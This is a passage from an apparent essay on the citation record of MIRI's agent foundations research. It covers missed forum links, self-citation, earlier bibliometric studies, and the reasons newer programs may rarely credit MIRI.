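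The tiling paper has the worst citation records of the three because it usually circulates as an early draft on MIRI's website. "Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents" misspells Herreshoff's name and gives the draft's address. A person would recognise the reference, but a program that compares names, titles and addresses may not. The total could therefore omit a citation from one of the papers that engage most closely with the tiling problem.

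#### Forum posts and hyperlinks

Databases of scholarly papers mostly ignore links between forum posts. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists 259 comments on the announcement of the tiling paper, and probably none of them counts as a citation in any such database.

A formal paper can also cite MIRI's work indirectly, through another source. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda and a LessWrong post from July 2025, "Unbounded Embedded Agency". That post links to the single-page version of Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency". A database that records the paper's citation of the post will not record the post's link to "Embedded Agency".

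The most important missing links come from two posts by Wentworth, "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" (August 2019) and "What is Abstraction?" (December 2019). Both link to *Embedded World-Models*, one of the four main parts of Demski and Garrabrant's sequence. Wentworth therefore explicitly presented abstraction as a way to approach MIRI's problem six years before "Natural Latents", whose reference list contains no work by MIRI. The posts are much better evidence of influence than his later forum remark about agent foundations, because they are dated and their links are explicit.

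#### Self-citation

Some of the citations are self-citations. Jessica Taylor, for example, co-wrote both the 2025 paper on grains of truth and the three older oracle papers it cites. These citations are still worth counting because the new proofs depend on the old results, but they are no evidence that the results reached anyone new.

Citations from colleagues are harder to classify. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld 2023) presents a theory close to logical induction, which Oesterheld developed with Demski, then at MIRI. Demski is not an author of "Logical Induction", so citing it there would not strictly be self-citation, but it would be weak evidence that the ideas spread beyond MIRI. The sample of twelve leaves this paper out because its citation of "Logical Induction" is unconfirmed.

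### Earlier studies of the field

Existing bibliometric studies are of limited help, mainly because of what they cover. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* groups papers by their citations, but covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used only papers indexed in Scopus. That database consists mainly of journals, books and conference proceedings, so a study limited to it cannot cover a theory whose main texts are a website draft, a preprint and a series of posts.

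Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) observed in *Understanding AI alignment research* that alignment researchers use several media to share ideas quickly, which makes the field hard for newcomers to survey. A useful citation count for agent foundations would therefore have to include both forum posts and papers.

*What Holds AI Safety Together* maps co-authorship across 200 papers by 1,815 authors. The students who wrote it considered citation analysis but decided against it. In the discussion below their post, they explained that nobody had a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much more ambiguous than co-authorship, since people cite work to reject it as well as to build on it.

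They were answering a commenter who had called 200 papers a narrow base and pointed out that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) alone had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. But the commenter also expected that many of those would have to be filtered out as irrelevant to safety. Any totals obtained later for the three works will need the same filtering before anyone compares them.

More than 95% of the authors in the co-authorship study belonged to a single connected network. This is only weak evidence that everyone in AI safety is close enough to hear about everyone else's ideas, because a chain of co-authors can be long and the students chose papers that the field already regards as important. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by contrast, found that over 80% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences stayed within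 either safety or ethics. If neighbouring fields with overlapping concerns rarely work together, it would be unsurprising if a physicist and a logician also cited different literatures.

"A Genealogy of AI Safety" is the only one of these studies that reaches a conclusion about agent foundations. It classifies this line of research as "faded" because the events it records become rare after 2021 and end with MIRI's change of direction in 2024. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Agent foundations barely appears in the study's keyword counts before 2024. The study attributes this to the term being new, but MIRI's research agenda had used the term in its title since 2016. A likelier reason is that theorists name their papers after particular problems, and none of the three works has "agent foundations" in its title.

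The study's categories also affect the result. It places singular learning theory within interpretability and lists Simplex as an interpretability organisation. If either program had taken over a problem from MIRI, the study would have recorded that one direction declined and another grew, but not that the two were connected.

### Three explanations for a low count

#### Separate programs

The newer programs may cite MIRI so little because they owe it little. Showing this would require notes, drafts or publications proving that their central ideas existed before their founders encountered agent foundations. The mathematics of singular learning theory and computational mechanics clearly did, since Watanabe's book dates from 2009 and Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem from 2001. But someone could take a theorem from physics and still learn from MIRI why it might matter for AI safety.

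The founders' own accounts help with that second question. Riechers and Shai say they came to alignment from physics and neuroscience, and Dalrymple and his co-authors trace their framework to several existing agendas. These accounts are not conclusive, since people forget where they first heard an idea and tend to remember the sources their own discipline respects.

#### Forums and conversation

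Ideas can also spread without being formally cited. Their influence would then show up in links in early forum posts, acknowledgements, and shared mentors, but rarely in the finished papers. Wentworth's work on abstraction fits this pattern closely. Mentors can also pass on work that their students never cite. MATS introduces Demski to applicants as "best known for Embedded Agency", so Demski's students presumably know that work.

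Interviews could show which contacts actually influenced a researcher's work. One researcher may have learned nothing from a talk by Garrabrant, while another may have changed subject because of one conversation. It would help to ask researchers which problem they were trying to solve before they found their present theory, and to compare their answers with posts from the time. Interviews would be especially useful for tracing the work that MIRI kept private after 2017.

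#### Common property

People can stop citing a successful idea because everyone knows it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few people cite Newton when they use calculus. "A Genealogy of AI Safety" describes something similar for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The number of papers matching its search terms rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it went from a safety technique to standard practice in machine learning.

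If agent foundations has gone the same way, its vocabulary should be spreading while a shrinking share of papers credits MIRI. There are a few possible signs of this. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" without citing Demski and Garrabrant, who similarly call it dualistic. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is a reinforcement learning paper, yet it defines an embedded agent as one that its environment simulates, and attributes the agent's limits to being part of a larger computation.

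Shared words alone, however, are poor evidence. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" in 2012, six years before Demski and Garrabrant's posts, so a later author could have taken the word "embedded" from them. A better test would be to collect every paper since 2012 that defines an embedded agent and compare their definitions and references. If early papers cited Demski and Garrabrant and later ones repeated the definition without a citation, the idea would have become familiar enough to use without citation. If the definitions had always differed, we would have no reason to suppose they had a common source.

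Researchers can also keep working on a problem after dropping the method used in the paper that introduced it. In a discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling, one participant suggested that the Löbian obstacle might not be so central. Someone, apparently Demski, replied, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling," and explained that results based on probability seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Someone who joined that project would work directly on MIRI's problem, with one of MIRI's former researchers, and might have no mathematical reason to cite the 2013 paper.
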